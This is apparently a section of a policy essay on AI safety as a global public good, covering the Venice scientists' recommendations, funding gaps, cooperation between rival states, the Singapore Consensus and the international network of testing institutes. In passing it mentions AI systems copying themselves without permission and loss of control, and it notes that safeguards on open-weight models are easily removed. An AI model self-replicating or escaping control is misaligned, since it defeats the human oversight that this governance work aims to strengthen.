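The scientists in Venice made the heaviest demands. Their meeting belonged to a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, prints their recommendations in full. (Gardels also co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting.) They wanted three things:

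- **An international body** to bring national safety authorities together and make sure that states adopt minimum measures, such as registering powerful models.
- **Proof of safety** from developers, who would have to show that their systems won't cross agreed red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.
- **Independent research funds** that would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

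Governments have not come close to meeting the recommendation to spend a third of AI research and development budgets on safety. The UK-led Alignment Project, one of the largest pooled funds, has £27 million, which would be a third of global spending on AI research and development only if that spending totalled £81 million.

In their first recommendation, the scientists suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards, which might reduce free riding. Other countries can't exclude a careless country from the benefits of a safer world, but they can refuse to buy its AI products. This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, and it would work best if the largest markets took part.

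Treating scientific understanding as the public good is much less controversial, because countries can share a survey of AI risks without agreeing on what anyone must do about them. But a government can accept every finding in the survey and still refuse to regulate its companies.

The UN advisory body was more concerned with countries that have little AI of their own. It recommended an international scientific panel, an exchange for standards, a network to train people and a global fund to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The fund could help a small country test the systems it imports, but it could also spend all its money on computers and training and none on research into controlling advanced AI.

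The Chinese government moved further from safety in July 2025, when its Global AI Governance Action Plan said that AI could be an international public good that benefits humanity. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new organisation for international cooperation on AI that month. On this view, the main duty is to share the technology, and the clearest breach is the American restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. A country whose companies already publish their models can meet much of this duty at little extra cost.

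AI technology isn't a public good by the usual test, since companies can charge for access to it. Publishing a model's weights makes it much more like a public good, but also makes it harder to keep safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that people can remove the safeguards from such models fairly easily, and that nobody can recall a model after its release. It cites estimates that the best open models are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Sharing AI more widely could therefore increase the need for safety research without funding it.

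### Three difficulties with the idea

Blomquist and colleagues support treating AI safety as a global public good, but identify three difficulties. The first is that responsibility shared by everyone can weaken the duties of the few companies and states that create most of the risk. A leading developer could agree that the whole world should work on safety and use this as an excuse to do no more than anyone else.

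Climate negotiators also had to divide costs among countries with unequal responsibility for the problem, and they adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". A safety fund could follow the same principle. Suppose 200 countries want to raise $1 billion. Equal shares would cost each country $5 million, including many where no one has trained a large model. If countries instead paid in proportion to the computing power their companies used for training, a country with 60% of the total would pay $600 million and most countries would pay almost nothing.

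Blomquist and colleagues also suggest building international rules up from national ones, as countries did for nuclear power, aviation and food. This approach keeps it clear who is responsible at each level. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident, for example, first led to better nuclear safety in the United States and later contributed to international standards. But the approach worked partly because the accident left most of the world unharmed, and the first serious loss of control over an AI system might cause much wider harm.

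The second difficulty is that safety research can also make AI more capable, which mostly affects profits when companies compete but can affect military power when the rivals are states. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on the principles of a safety method without the sensitive details. This would help other countries less than full publication would, and both governments would first have to trust the same intermediary.

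The third difficulty is fairness to poorer countries. Suppose every new model needs an independent audit that costs $2 million. That is 0.2% of what a large developer might spend on a $1 billion model, but a fifth of the money of a start-up in Nairobi that has $10 million. Governments of poorer countries may reasonably suspect that such rules protect established companies, as many feared that limits on emissions would stop them from industrialising.

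The Venice scientists' plan would avoid much of this burden, because models below an early-warning level of capability would need only limited testing. But the plan would not give poorer countries a say in setting that level. Blomquist and colleagues warn that countries left out of these decisions could lose the early benefits of AI and any influence over later rules. Paying for experts from poorer countries to take part would cost little compared with the research.

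### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country. It could speed up AI development everywhere, help a rival in particular, reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in the electricity grid, or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage.

| Kind of research | Example | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
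| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used for training | One side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Work in the open and reward people who find flaws |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Keep to subjects that both sides already understand |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster | A partner uses it to build something harmful | Share narrower tools, such as testing software |
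| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack | The tests help a rival develop the same ability | Start with less sensitive subjects, such as bias |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" judges verification and protocols to be easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't rule out the latter two. Verification is relatively safe because it usually confirms a claim that a company or government has already made. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, observers could use only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Inspectors of a data centre could work under similar limits, so that they learned how much computing power it contained but little about its security.

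Evaluations are riskier because testers try to find the most that a model can do. Researchers discovered that some models solved many problems much better when told to "think step by step". This helped testers, but anyone with a model could also use it to get better results. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a hostile government measure its progress towards building that ability.

These rankings are judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. This gap matters because the safest things to share may also be the least useful. Rivals can agree on a protocol at little risk mainly because it records what both already know. Verification is more promising because neither side has good methods yet and both would need them for any treaty.

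American and Chinese academics have been much more willing to cooperate than their governments. They write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers on AI safety. Their governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI only in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

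### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Chinese universities and laboratories. In the resulting document, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, point out several "areas of mutual interest", where a company or country would benefit from sharing what it knows even with competitors:

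- **Risk thresholds:** the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards.
- **Warnings:** news that a model has an ability that criminals anywhere could misuse.
- **Incident records:** what happened when an AI system caused serious harm.
- **Management methods:** which company procedures for controlling risk work and which fail.

Cooperation on AI safety between rivals has been compared with that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. The comparison is reasonable for sharing incident records among AI companies, since an accident at one can damage trust in all of them. It is weaker for countries, because nobody can stop a government the way aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, and because rival governments, unlike the two aircraft makers, may expect to fight a war against each other.

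The list agrees closely with Bucknall and colleagues, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Tegmark and colleagues cite the Bucknall paper for the idea, and Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both documents. Still, the consensus shows that people from competing companies and countries can agree on a research agenda. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that safety was in everyone's interest, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing welcomed the document as a sign of shared commitment at a time of political division.

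A second meeting in May 2026 produced an updated version with contributors from 13 countries. They included people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and from a research academy under a Chinese ministry. None worked for the US federal government, although many came from American companies and universities. Casper and Mindermann asked the leaders of the main AI powers and companies to agree on sharing information and research "for the global public good".

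The new version says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

### The network of safety institutes

Governments cooperate on testing mainly through a network of public institutes they set up in November 2024. The network has ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and does not include China.

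The first joint test took place in October and November 2024, as the network was starting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes how American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already published, on school mathematics, reading and general knowledge in several languages. They met every week, recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, and compared two testing programs. The subjects were not especially dangerous, and the aim was to learn how differences in method affected the results. Bucknall and colleagues recommend this kind of low-risk work.

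Later exercises tested safety more directly. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a test of whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it with six other members, and the United States was not among those listed. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same department, describes another exercise led by the same three countries, which examined AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

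In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing. The new purpose is narrower, because measuring a model's behaviour doesn't make the model safe. The narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay. CAISI (2026), the US centre in the network, said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there as well as for high-quality measurement.

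The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, about 20 months after the network began. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as advice for independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping useful records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) expects businesses and governments to need such evaluators when they decide how to adopt AI. Members plan to work next on guidance for testing AI agents.

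The Canadian institute has also proposed that evaluators publish the purpose and method of their tests but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. This would make part of each evaluation a public good and keep the most dangerous part a club good.

Members fund their institutes separately, and the amounts differ greatly. Britain launched the forerunner of its institute with £100 million in 2023. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, and the American institute started with about $10 million. At the network's first meeting, members and foundations announced over $11 million for research on AI-generated media, which is mostly a present harm. Neither the San Diego announcement nor the one from Seoul in July 2026 committed any member to a specific sum.

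### Middle powers and the United States

Middle powers have done much of the practical work. Singapore hosted both meetings on research priorities, Britain coordinates the network, and both led the later joint tests with Japan. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI that are outside the main rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", sharing methods that the United States and China might keep to themselves. Such countries can also host meetings that neither superpower would attend in the other's capital.

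In the earlier example, ten middle powers together spend more than the United States would alone, though each would spend very little separately. But they can't assume that their money would add to American money. If they paid $1.44 billion between them, the United States would already have more research than it was willing to buy for itself, and could stop paying. If it did, the world would gain only $440 million of research.

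Money also gives middle powers little control over the companies that build the strongest models. British researchers can study a new American model before its release only if the company lets them or American law requires it. A group of middle powers could make testing a condition of selling in their countries, as the Venice scientists proposed, but each country would be tempted to relax the rule to get new products sooner.

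The US government has made binding rules less likely. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in November 2026 the government said it opposed robust regulation. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, report that Chinese officials have also pushed back against calls for an AI slowdown and that Chinese technology and policy experts are sceptical.

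Even while opposing regulation, the United States could fund studies, share warnings and help write testing standards without restricting any company. The Venice plan would be much harder to carry out because it depends on states forcing developers to register models, submit to audits and prove that their systems are safe. Without American participation, those duties would not bind the companies that matter most.

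### Has the wording moved money?

The clearest effect of calling AI safety a global public good has been that more statements now describe it that way. The description has also helped scientists from rival countries find common ground, and the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel that a UN advisory body had recommended. These are real achievements, but they do not include a budget for research.

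The Alignment Project is the best candidate for funding that resulted from calling AI safety a global public good, since several governments pay for research that any country can use. But Britain was already spending on AI safety in 2023, before the Venice meeting, so the meeting's wording probably didn't prompt it to start. Blomquist and colleagues list as an open question how far the language of global public goods has led to collective action.

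Appeals to national security seem to raise more money. In October 2026 EconoTimes counted £415 million of British AI funding for security programmes, about 15 times the Alignment Project's funding. Blomquist and colleagues expected that treating AI safety as a security issue would attract resources, but warned that it could also narrow the range of risks governments consider and make them less willing to share results. If a government keeps its research secret for security reasons, countries that could not afford to fund that research gain little from it.
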